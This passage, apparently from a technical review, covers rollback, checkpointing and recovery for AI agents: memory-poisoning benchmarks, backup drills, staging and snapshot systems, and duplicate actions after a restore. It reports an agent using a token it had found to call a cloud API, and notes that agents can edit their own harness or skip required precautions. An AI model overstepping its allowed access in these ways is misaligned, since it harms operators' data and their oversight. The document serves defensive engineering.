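Removing a false memory without losing the good ones is also difficult. In *MemSecBench*, Chen and colleagues tried to plant a malicious memory in each of 310 scenarios, using 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. Where the memory persisted, they asked the agent to repair its memory without telling it which entry was bad.

On average, the agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of these cases, but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. A test that measured only removal would have made the repairs look much better than they were. An agent that erased its entire memory would always have passed such a test.

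The results also varied greatly between setups. With the same model and memory system, the agent succeeded in 93% of cases in one harness and 24% in the other. An operator can't assume a repair method will work as well in a different harness. A language model graded most of the results, and it agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time.

Recording where each memory came from can make the clean-up easier. Munirathinam planted 30 harmful entries in a memory store and compared seven ways of removing them. The score combined three measures:

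- Score = harmonic mean (harmful entries removed, useful entries kept) × resistance to the harmful entries coming back.

The harmonic mean is low if either value is low, so doing nothing and erasing everything both score zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Searching for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the planted entries sounded plausible.

No automatic method could remove a harmful instruction embedded in a genuine memory from a trusted source without also destroying the genuine part. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. The exact scores are weak evidence because Munirathinam built the tool and the benchmark. But any method that relies on an entry's source will have trouble when a trusted source contains something false.

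### What a restore drill should record

Researchers have proposed ways to roll back agents more often than they have measured whether recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The survey also found no measured targets for recovery time or acceptable data loss.

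The figure of 27 is approximate. When two people labelled the same sample, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as covering rollback. The total also combines works on restoring stored facts, reversing half-finished tasks and undoing effects outside the system. Still, Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so a narrow search probably doesn't explain why they found so little. Their search ended in June 2026, before the self-state experiments appeared.

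Operators therefore have to measure recovery on their own systems. A drill can reveal that a backup doesn't restore while there is still time to fix it. GitLab's engineers learned only during an outage that they couldn't restore from their exports. For agents, a drill should also test whether the backup survives an attempt to destroy it and whether the operator can identify a clean copy.

The table shows what the shop might record if it ran a drill on a test copy of its systems. The results are invented.

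| What to record | Example result |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent's identities could delete the backup, shorten its retention or destroy its key | The platform refused all three attempts |
| When the damage happened and when someone noticed | Noon on day 0; noon on day 10 |
| Which copy the operator chose, and why | Day 0; the prices in the day 1 copy were wrong |
| Time from the start of the outage until the shop worked again | 5 hours, against a target of 4 |
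| Whether the restored data was correct | Row counts and file hashes matched; a test order succeeded |
| Legitimate work lost, before and after replaying the log | 2,100 orders before; 30 after |
| What remains unrepaired or untested | The search index and one of the agent's memory summaries |

The last row matters because agents make new data from old. A false memory may survive in a summary, search index or saved procedure after the original entry is removed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that anyone reporting a recovery should state which of these derived items they repaired and tested, which they couldn't reach, and what remains uncertain. Without such a list, an operator might restore the main database and then let the agent copy the same false information back from a summary.

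The checks shouldn't rely on the agent's account of its own repair. When Ding and colleagues tested how several memory systems handled deletions and withdrawn permissions, their test program determined the final result itself instead of accepting each system's report. For the shop, a separate script could compare the restored files with hashes stored where the agent can't access them.

A drill is more realistic if the person restoring the data doesn't know when the damage happened. One employee could corrupt a few prices on a randomly chosen day, and another could try to find the last clean copy using only the backups and logs. The shop should include the time this takes when it estimates how long to keep its backups.

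## Systems that hold back or undo an agent's changes

Restoring a backup usually discards good work along with the damage. Some newer systems avoid this by keeping the agent's changes apart from the real files until a person accepts them, or by recording enough about each change to reverse it later. Either method can be much faster than restoring a backup, but it covers only the changes that pass through the system, and an agent with administrative rights may be able to delete the system's records.

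### What agent tools save

Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that save and restore an agent's state and found three common boundaries on what they recover. LangGraph and CrewAI, two software libraries for building agents, save the agent's own record of its task. The coding agent Cline and the general-purpose agent Hermes save the files in the project folder. E2B, a service that gives agents virtual machines to work on, saves the whole machine, including its disk and memory.

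| Tool | What a checkpoint contains | When the tool makes one | What a restore leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and steps still to run | After each round of steps, once the developer turns saving on | Files, running programs, other systems |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agents' memory | By default, after each completed task | Files, running programs, other systems |
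| Hermes | Project files | Before it writes a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive, if the user has turned this on | Running programs, installed software, files elsewhere, other systems |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Running programs, installed software, files elsewhere, other systems |
| E2B | The virtual machine's disk and memory | When the developer's program asks for one | Other systems |

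Suppose the online shop's agent deletes a folder of product photos during a LangGraph task. If the operator returns the task to the checkpoint before the deletion, the agent's record no longer includes the messages about it, but the photos are still gone. LangGraph then repeats everything after the checkpoint, including the agent's commands, so the agent may delete something else. CrewAI instead skips the tasks it has recorded as complete.

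Hermes could restore the photos if they were in the project folder and it had made a checkpoint before they were deleted. But a script that deletes files without an obvious delete command might not trigger a checkpoint. By default, Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB and keeps only 20 checkpoints per project. Cline makes a checkpoint after any terminal command, so it doesn't have to detect dangerous ones. It lets the user restore the files, the task history or both, though restoring only one can leave the agent with a record that no longer matches the files.

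An E2B snapshot can restore even a running database inside the virtual machine, but not the shop's production database, which has its own server.

Whether an agent can continue after a crash depends on which parts of its state are restored. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed, interrupted each one at a random point and tried to resume it. When they restored only the conversation, 28% of the tasks succeeded. Restoring the files as well raised this to only 34%, because later steps often depended on programs that had been running in memory. Starting again from the beginning worked, but took about 1.55 times as long.

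### Holding changes back until someone accepts them

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built after analysing 290 reports of agents misusing files, sits between the agent's commands and the computer's real files. It works in four steps:

1. When a command changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store. When a command deletes or renames a file, YoloFS only notes this in a journal. The agent sees the files as it has changed them, while the originals stay untouched. This is called staging.
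2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also go forward again if returning was the mistake.
3. When a command tries to open a file that has no fixed rule, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user, who can answer for that one occasion or set a rule. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission. It covers the one thing that snapshots can't, since nothing can make an agent unread a password.
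4. At the end, the user reviews the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't do either of these things, and it can't change the access rules.

If the shop's agent runs a clean-up script that also deletes the product photos, they disappear from the agent's view but remain on the disk. The agent sees them in the list of deleted files and can undo the command. If it doesn't, the user can still reject the deletion in the final review.

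Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a tool for tidying up code also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one project, where it decompiled the program before asking the user. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal. For example, one script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which Claude Code took to be part of releasing the software. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them.

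The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, which made a missing file easy to spot. In a project with thousands of changed files, both the agent and the user would be more likely to overlook one. The test also didn't measure how carefully people review the final list, and people who accept most permission prompts may accept most lists too.

YoloFS interfered little with ordinary work. Claude Code completed 99% of 112 routine file tasks with it and 98% without it, and needed the user's input 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Reading and writing a large file was at most about 2% slower than on the ordinary file system. In a longer test of repeatedly changing and building the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

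### Saving a whole sandbox after every step

YoloFS doesn't restore running programs. A snapshot of the whole sandbox does, but it takes longer. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that E2B took about 1.07 seconds to save a sandbox and 0.42 seconds to restore one. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and at that speed, saving after each of 300 steps would add more than five minutes to a task.

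Most of this work is unnecessary, because each step changes little. In the coding tasks Dong and colleagues studied, an average step changed 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Their system, DeltaBox, therefore saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the layer that holds the latest changes and puts an empty one on top, so a rollback only has to switch to an older set of layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the running process and starts a new process from that copy. The two processes share memory until one changes it.

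DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save, and it does this while the agent is waiting for the model's next response. A rollback takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if DeltaBox has removed the frozen process from memory and has to use a copy on disk. On tasks where the agent searched through many possible solutions, saving and restoring took 1–2% of the total time, compared with 39–51% for the other systems tested.

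DeltaBox is designed for this kind of search and for training models, so it automatically deletes snapshots that the search can no longer use. An operator who discovers damage a week later needs the kind of old snapshot that DeltaBox deletes.

Crab reduces the number of checkpoints. A monitor in the operating system observes what each turn changed, and Crab then saves the files, the memory, both or neither. The text of a command is a poor guide to what it will change, because a command such as `python script.py` could do almost anything. Shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls in the recorded tasks. More than three quarters of turns changed nothing that a later restore would need.

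In tests with one crash per task, Crab recovered correctly every time and kept the total time within 1.9% of an uninterrupted run. Runs that saved everything after every turn took up to 3.78 times as long as an uninterrupted run when 96 sandboxes shared one machine, because the sandboxes competed for its disks. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) explains that Crab also gives the agent stored responses after a restore so that it doesn't repeat completed actions.

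Both systems show that frequent checkpoints are practical. But the crashes in Crab's main tests were injected faults that stopped a healthy agent partway through. If the agent has deleted something by mistake, someone also has to notice the mistake and choose which checkpoint to restore.

### Letting the agent go back and try again

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent decide when to roll back. The system saves the conversation and the project files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the conversation and the files together and adds the note to the conversation.

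One task shows how AgentRewind differs from the alternatives. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of images without altering six deliberately broken test files. In every approach traced in detail, the agent ran into trouble at the cataloguing step. An agent that could only carry on used a wrong setting that overwrote the six files, and its replacements didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from scratch got the test files back each time but lost its finished repairs, and failed 26 times. The agent with AgentRewind also used the wrong setting, but it returned to the moment before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

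AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. In a second test, the agent resumed 50 failed runs from the point of failure. It completed 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

The researchers built this set of tasks themselves, and it suits their system well because many of the tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. After each attempt, the agent also learned which requirement it had failed first, which an operator's agent may not be told. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

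Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Rewinding the conversation without also restoring the files, or without the note, was worse than never rewinding. If the files are not restored, the agent returns to an earlier point in the conversation but finds the results of work it no longer remembers. Without the note, it is likely to repeat its mistake.

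#### When a restore would repeat the mistake

Other evidence suggests that repeated mistakes are common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote programs. A language model read each run, identified the first error that led to the failure, and judged whether restoring the agents' own state to just before that error would have been enough.

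Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs (37%). In 56 others, the error was in the plan, the description of the task or a rule about when to stop, so the agents would probably have made it again after a restore. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared data that the restore wouldn't have reached. The first error typically came less than a fifth of the way through a run, so going back far enough would also have discarded most of the work.

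These judgements are uncertain because the researchers didn't rerun the agents and nobody checked a sample of the model's labels. People had earlier marked the step they considered decisive in 88 of the runs, and the model's label was within one step of theirs in 59% of those. But the two labels differ slightly in meaning, because an early error may become decisive only later.

The 37% is also a poor estimate of how often rollback would recover deleted data. The runs failed because the agents gave a wrong answer or none, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system. If an agent deletes the shop's orders because of a bad plan, restoring the table recovers them. But the operator has to correct the plan before letting the agent continue, or it may delete the orders again.

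#### When later work depends on the failed step

Undoing a step can also cause problems if other work has already used its result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that proposes meeting times in one step and sends invitations in the next. If the first step turns out to have used an outdated calendar, most software would let the assistant undo and repeat it. But the invitations would still be in people's inboxes, possibly for a time that is no longer among the proposed times.

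The DART system restores a single step only after it identifies which step failed and finds a checkpoint that belongs to that step. It also checks that no completed later work has used the step's results and that the developer's rules allow the step's effects to be reversed. If any of these conditions is not met, DART runs the whole task again.

DART allowed 35 of 47 test recoveries and blocked the other 12. Yang and colleagues found no unsafe approvals and no unnecessary blocks, but with only 35 approvals, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as about 8%. In one scheduling test, restoring an ordinary LangGraph checkpoint always failed. DART succeeded after repeating a single step, while running the whole task again succeeded but repeated about 25 steps.

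DART needs someone to specify in advance each step's inputs and outputs, and which effects are final. This is realistic for a booking assistant with a fixed sequence of steps, but much harder for an agent that can type any command into a shell. DART also responds only to visible failures, such as an error message, and a command that deletes the wrong database usually runs without an error.

### Reversing changes on another system

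When an agent changes a database on someone else's server, a checkpoint can't restore it, but a second command can sometimes reverse the change. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long database operation split into smaller steps, each paired with a compensating action to reverse it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

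Suppose the shop processes an order by reserving a bicycle (T1), charging the customer's card (T2) and booking a courier (T3). The compensating actions are releasing the bicycle (C1) and refunding the card (C2).

- If everything works: T1, T2, T3.
- If the courier booking fails: T1, T2, C2, C1.

The second sequence leaves the shop's stock and balance as they were, apart from any fees, but the customer still sees a charge and a refund on their statement.

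In 2003, Aaron Brown and David Patterson applied a related idea to mistakes by system administrators. They built an e-mail service that recorded its users' requests separately from the stored mail. After a mistake, the administrator could restore an earlier state, repair the fault and replay the requests, much as Ancora does for web applications.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots and compensating actions to undo an agent's changes. It takes snapshots of a local sandbox and sends the agent's requests to outside services through a proxy, a program that passes them on and keeps a record. In the paper's comparison, none of the nine earlier systems fully coordinates the recovery of local and remote data.

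When the agent changes a database, the proxy copies the affected rows, makes the change, and records which rows it touched. These steps form one transaction, so either all three take effect or none does. To roll back, Planarian uses the copies to reverse the changes, starting with the most recent, and then restores the sandbox. The proxy blocks any request it cannot reverse. In system and database administration tasks, these measures added 1–3% to the completion time.

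The method assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If the agent cuts the price of a bicycle from $500 to $50 and an employee then corrects it to $450, a rollback would restore the $500 price and erase the correction. A busy shop can't easily avoid such overlaps, so Planarian is better suited to a database that only the agent uses than to a live production database. The prototype also supports only database commands, and a developer would have to write separate rules for payments, e-mail or cloud servers.

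### An agent with the operator's rights

Staging and undo both depend on every change going through the system, which is hard to guarantee when the agent has administrative rights. YoloFS stages changes to files, but an agent that uses a cloud token to delete the shop's database server doesn't change any local file. A database on the same machine may also be unprotected, because the agent's command goes to the database engine, which writes to the real disk if it runs outside YoloFS. Planarian's proxy would record that command, unless the agent found a database password and connected to the database directly.

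The PocketOS agent took this kind of shortcut when it called Railway's API with a token it had found. YoloFS might have stopped the agent from reading the token, because by default it prompts for permission before a command opens files in the user's home directory. It doesn't prompt for files inside the project, so the outcome would have depended on where the token was.

The agent must also be unable to delete the records needed for the undo. If it can delete them, they protect no better than a backup kept in the same account. The table shows where several systems keep their records and how an agent with broad rights might reach them. The ways of reaching them are inferred from the systems' designs, and the tests described above didn't include an agent that tried to destroy the records.

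| System | Where the records are | How the agent might destroy them |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | A database that the developer chooses | By using the database's login |
| Hermes and Cline | A separate Git store, normally on the user's machine | By deleting it through the shell |
| YoloFS | The real disk, beneath the agent's view of the files | By starting a program outside that view |
| Crab | The machine that hosts the sandbox | By administering or deleting that machine |
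| Planarian | The sandbox's host and, apparently, tables in the remote database | By administering the host or using another database login |
| E2B | E2B's cloud service | By using the customer's key for the service |

YoloFS protects its records better than Hermes or Cline does. The operating system's kernel rejects any request to commit changes or alter the access rules if it comes from one of the agent's commands. This works only while the agent's commands stay inside YoloFS. If the agent could log in to the same machine again over the network, the new session would presumably run outside YoloFS, with access to both the original files and the staged ones.

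Some security systems use rollback to defend against attackers, and they depend on a similar assumption. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that returns to a checkpoint when it detects that hidden instructions have influenced the agent. The harness reduced the success rate of attacks by about 42% on average. The design assumes that the attacker can't modify the harness's code. But a coding agent that runs as the operator can often edit any program the operator has installed, possibly including its own harness. The assumption therefore holds only if the harness runs and stores its checkpoints under an identity that the agent can't use.

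An operator can meet both conditions more easily by giving the agent a sandbox with no production credentials and keeping the checkpoints outside the sandbox. The agent can then make and undo mistakes freely, and a person or a separate system applies the accepted changes to production. This works well for writing software, but less well for administrative tasks such as repairing a live database.

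Staging protects the original files only until someone accepts the changes. If the shop's operator approves a list of 400 changed files and one of them contains wrong prices, YoloFS writes those prices to the real disk. An operator who notices the error ten days later needs a backup from before the approval.

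## What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores only the state inside the recovery boundary. Suppose the online shop's agent pays a supplier, e-mails customers a wrong price and posts a customer list on a public website. The operator can restore the agent and the shop's database to their state an hour earlier, but the supplier still has the money, the customers still have the e-mail, and anyone who copied the list still has it. A restored database can also differ from the records held by outside services, as PocketOS found with Stripe's billing records.

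*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. If the agent deletes the shop's listing on another company's marketplace, the second condition may fail, because only the marketplace can restore the listing. A leaked password fails the third condition. Changing the password stops further use, but no backup can undo what someone has already read with it.

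Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes. They put 333, mostly tools that only read, in the class that needs no undoing, and 115 of the other 203 (57%) in the least reversible class. These draft ratings were made with AI assistance and may overstate how reversible the tools are. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, and agreed with the draft on 75 but judged 67 to be less reversible.

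### The output commit problem

Researchers met this difficulty long before there were AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) points out that a printer can't take back a printed character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed. So before a program sends anything to the outside world, the system has to make sure it can restore the state the program sends it from. Researchers call this the output commit problem. If the system fails to do this, the program may restart from a point before a payment, with no record of having made it, and pay again.

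One classic solution is to log every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message, before any output that depends on it leaves the system. After a crash, the program restarts from its checkpoint, replays the log and makes the same decisions as before. This works only if the system can identify and record everything that might vary. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so an agent that queries the model again after a restore may take a different action.

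A simpler solution is to have the service that receives the request detect repeats. The caller attaches a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, and the service acts on each key only once. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result if the same key arrives again. A program that has no confirmation of a charge can therefore safely repeat the request with the same key. Stripe returns an error if the key is reused with different details.

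Stripe keeps these keys for at least 24 hours, and Lead Bank's expire after 48. If the shop's operator restores a checkpoint from three days ago and the agent repeats a charge, reusing the original key may not prevent a second payment.

### When a restored agent writes a new key

The key also has to be the same on the second attempt, and a restored agent may not remember it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give this example:

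1. A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The system saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank sends the $500.
3. The agent crashes before the next checkpoint, and the system restores the first one.
4. The agent sees that the transfer is still to be done. It makes up another reference and sends the request again.
5. The bank has never seen this reference, so it sends another $500. Bob now has $1,000.

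Each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records because each has its own reference. Another crash and restore could add a third.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring a checkpoint leads an agent to repeat a bank transfer. They used Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected transfers with a reused reference. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten without a restore did. The restore therefore caused the duplicates, but the trials don't measure how often they would occur in ordinary work, because the researchers always placed the checkpoint just before the transfer.

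Newer models use idempotency keys well when they can still see the first attempt. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services whose requests sometimes timed out or returned errors. When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of the tests with faults, and the share of tests with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. When the first request was still being processed, agents retried with the original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. They used a new key only twice, and both times this caused a duplicate.

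But those agents still had the first request in their conversation. A rollback removes it, so even a careful model can't reuse a key that it wrote after the checkpoint. The key should therefore be part of the checkpoint, or ordinary software should compute it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use a hash, a code that is always the same for the same data:

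- Key = hash(agent, type of action, content of the request, time period).

This means the model doesn't have to remember anything, but the key still changes if the restored agent rewords the payment's description or resumes in a later time period. For the shop, a key based only on the supplier's invoice number would be more stable, but it would also block a legitimate second instalment on the same invoice unless the software numbered the instalments.

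### Approvals that come back

A restore can also return a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. If someone then restores the agent to its state just after the approval, the agent has the approval again and no memory of using it. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine may accept it for a second deletion, possibly of another customer's data.

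Zheng and colleagues used a simulated approval service to test whether an approval could be reused after the agent was rolled back. Reuse succeeded in both trials when the service checked only the approval's digital signature. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. Two trials are very few, but the result makes sense because rolling back the agent doesn't change a list on another server.

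The list has to stay outside the restore, though, because a restore can bring back access that should have ended. Zheng and colleagues cite a fault report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of Vault's database. Kaya and colleagues' experiments showed a different problem, in which an unwanted administrator account survived a restore.

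Zheng and colleagues propose preventing both repeated payments and reused approvals with ACRFence, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the record, ignoring details that naturally vary, such as the reference number. If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier response without repeating the action. If the purpose differs, for instance because the money would go to someone else, ACRFence blocks the request until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task. The researchers call this rule replay-or-fork.

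They haven't implemented it, so nobody knows how well it works. The second model could make mistakes, such as treating two genuine $500 orders from the same supplier as one. Still, something like it seems to be needed. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the 12 agent frameworks they examined guarantees an outside action will happen exactly once. Users of these frameworks had reported resent e-mails and repeated charges, though some of the reports involve ordinary retries rather than restores.

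### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

Duplicate payments are one of five failures that Wu and colleagues describe in *Safe to Resume?*. In each, the checkpoint is intact and the restore works as designed, but the agent continues from facts that are no longer consistent with each other.

| What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves something out | The agent's record that it checked a file comes back, but the file returns as an older, unchecked version | 67.2% |
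| The checkpoint combines different moments | The files come from before a repair and the passed test from after it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list still includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
| The agent acts differently the second time | A random selection of tests misses a fault that the first selection found | 67.7% |
| The agent forgets an external effect | The agent creates a second cloud credential, and the first stays active with nobody keeping track of it | 2.3% |

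To measure these rates, the researchers ran 347 tasks from two existing benchmarks in each of LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and checked the outcome automatically. A run could have more than one failure. People then labelled all the results by hand, and their labels almost always matched the automatic checks.

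The study counted a difference if it could change the outcome of the task, and many of the tasks were exercises with files or a simulated household, so the high rates don't mean that two thirds of restores cause harm. The rate for forgotten effects was only 2.3% because few of the tasks changed anything on an outside service. An agent that handles payments all day would probably have a much higher rate.

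E2B had neither of the first two failures in any of its 347 runs. Its whole-machine snapshots capture the files and the running programs at the same moment. All 489 cases where the restored state came from different moments occurred in Hermes and Cline, which save the project files separately from the conversation. A whole-machine snapshot can still miss part of the agent's record if the agent keeps that part on another computer. It also can't make the model repeat its earlier choices, and about half of the E2B runs had the fourth failure.

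Changes in the outside world can be hard to spot because the agent's instructions look correct. In a demonstration with Cline, the agent was supposed to set up e-mail forwarding on a test mailbox. After a restore, its task history still named the test mailbox, but the mail service had since switched to a real one, so the agent set up forwarding there. The researchers also found 1,357 phrases in the saved records whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, including 222 uses of "now". If the shop's agent saves a plan to cancel all orders unpaid "as of now" and resumes a day later, it may cancel a different set of orders. Writing the date and time into the plan would avoid this.

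### Why the order of saving doesn't solve it

Saving a checkpoint right after each payment doesn't reliably prevent duplicate payments, because the agent may crash after paying but before saving. The restored agent then doesn't know about the payment and makes it again. If the agent instead records the payment as done before sending it, a crash between the two steps causes the restored agent to skip a payment that was never sent.

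Wu and colleagues tested two orders, acting before saving a checkpoint and saving before acting, in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources. They interrupted each workflow between the two steps, then resumed it from the latest checkpoint. The result was wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the save came first. The researchers chose when to interrupt the workflows, so these figures don't measure how often crashes occur between the two steps.

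An idempotency key can let the agent's software retry a payment after a crash without paying twice, if the service supports it. Before paying, the software saves the key and a note that the payment is about to happen. After a crash, it sends the request again with the saved key. If the first payment went through, the service returns the earlier result; otherwise, it makes the payment. Li proves that this method produces exactly one payment as long as the service never acts twice on the same key and the software keeps trying until it gets an answer.

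### Remedies and their limits

Many services don't accept keys. In Li's simulated services, which follow common industry practice, only two of the eleven kinds of action that could cause duplicates accepted one, and Li suspects that real services accept them even less often. Without a key, an agent can check whether the first request succeeded before sending another. This works well for ordinary lost replies, where the six strongest models caused duplicates in only 0.5% of tests. But when the first request was still being processed, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of tests, usually because they checked, found nothing and tried again.

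Waiting longer before checking makes duplicate payments less likely, but no fixed waiting time can rule them out unless the bank guarantees a maximum delay. Suppose an agent always completes a payment within a time T if its first request has failed. If the first request is merely slow and takes longer than T to appear in the bank's records, the agent sees the same evidence as if it had failed, so it sends the payment again and both go through. In tests with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that assumed requests would finish within an hour got exactly one result in 84% of cases and took about 50 minutes on average. Keys that software attached automatically reached 94% in a minute and a half.

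A durable record of external effects is useful even when a service doesn't accept keys. It lists each payment, message or new credential. It must be stored outside the folder or database that the operator restores, or a rollback will erase it along with the agent's memory. It also needs the same protection from the agent as a backup. The main limitation is the gap described above, because a crash can still occur between an action and its entry. If the entry is written before the action, the operator at least knows what to look for.

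#### Compensating actions

After an effect has happened, the operator can sometimes offset it with a refund, a correction or a replacement. Some systems try to automate this. SagaLLM, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, applies the saga method to agents and works out the compensating actions when it plans the task. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) reports that SagaLLM's published code failed when the RAC researchers ran it, and that they had to add a missing part and fix errors before they could compare it with their own system. In Ding and colleagues' survey, reversing external effects was even rarer than other kinds of rollback.

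A compensating action may also leave part of the harm in place. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. If the second charge overdrew the customer's account, the refund wouldn't cover the bank's fee. A second e-mail can correct a wrong price, but some customers will already have read the first and decided to shop elsewhere. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or if every available one would cost too much, so the classification depends partly on what the operator can afford.

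Rollback can also erase the records the agent needs to compensate for its earlier actions. To refund a payment, for example, the agent usually needs the payment's reference. If only the bank still has a record of the payment, it can go uncorrected until someone reconciles the accounts.

#### Checking permission again

A restored agent may rely on an approval that someone has since withdrawn. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested a system that checks the current authorisation immediately before every sensitive operation. They scripted 112 operations whose authorisation had changed, expired or become impossible to confirm since the agent made its plan. The system rejected all 112, while a version that relied on the authorisation from the start of the session allowed them all. The system with the repeated checks still completed all 16 recoveries in which the authorisation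 remained valid.

The study covers agents that replan after a tool fails. It involved no checkpoint restores, and a script rather than a model issued the final operations. The study is still relevant because a restored agent has the same problem of acting on old information.

Another part of the study tested seven mostly older models on tasks where agents had to take a precaution before each sensitive action, such as copying a file before changing it. When the service that provided the precaution failed, agents went ahead without it in 41 of 249 runs. These included 8 of the 84 runs with file tasks, where the precaution was a backup copy.

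A fresh check shows whether the agent may do something now, but not whether it has already done it. If the manager's approval for a supplier payment is still valid, the check will allow the payment again. Checks can also be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple check that blocks an action whenever the data has a new version number. Even a harmless audit note changes that number, so the check also blocks actions that are still safe.

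#### Delaying what can't be reversed

The remaining option is to hold back irreversible actions until someone or something has checked the whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox while the agent continues to work. At the end, the system examines all the steps together and either releases or discards the contents of the outbox. If the shop's agent prepares 2,000 e-mails with a wrong price, the operator can delete them before any customer sees one.

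The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that would break a rule if they ran normally, for instance by including a secret from a log file in a message. Cordon stopped all 45 before anything left the system. Methods based on existing defences, many of which look at one step at a time, stopped 14. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar delay, mainly to keep several agents from interfering with one another. It releases an irreversible action only when no earlier conflicting work can still arrive.

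Some actions can't wait in an outbox until the end. For example, an agent may need the bank's response to a payment before it can take the next step. Once a message has been sent, Cordon can only help with records and compensation. Like the staging systems for files, an outbox covers only the requests that go through it.

### Before the agent resumes

Some frameworks restore and restart an agent automatically after a crash. Turning this off is safer for an agent that can make payments, send messages or create credentials, because the operator can first check what happened after the checkpoint. Suppose the shop's agent crashes at 10:40 and the latest usable checkpoint is from 10:00. The operator might find the following effects from those 40 minutes.

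| External effect | Where to find it | What to do before the agent resumes |
|---|---|---|
| A $500 payment to a supplier | The bank's list of payments | Record it as done in the agent's task |
| 200 e-mails with a wrong price | The mail service's log | Send a correction and remove the e-mails from the task |
| A new cloud token | The cloud platform's audit log | Revoke it |
| A used approval to delete customer data | The approval service | Confirm that the service will reject it |
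| A customer list on a public website | The website's upload and access logs | Take it down and treat the data as disclosed |
| A deleted marketplace listing | The marketplace | Ask for its return or create it again |

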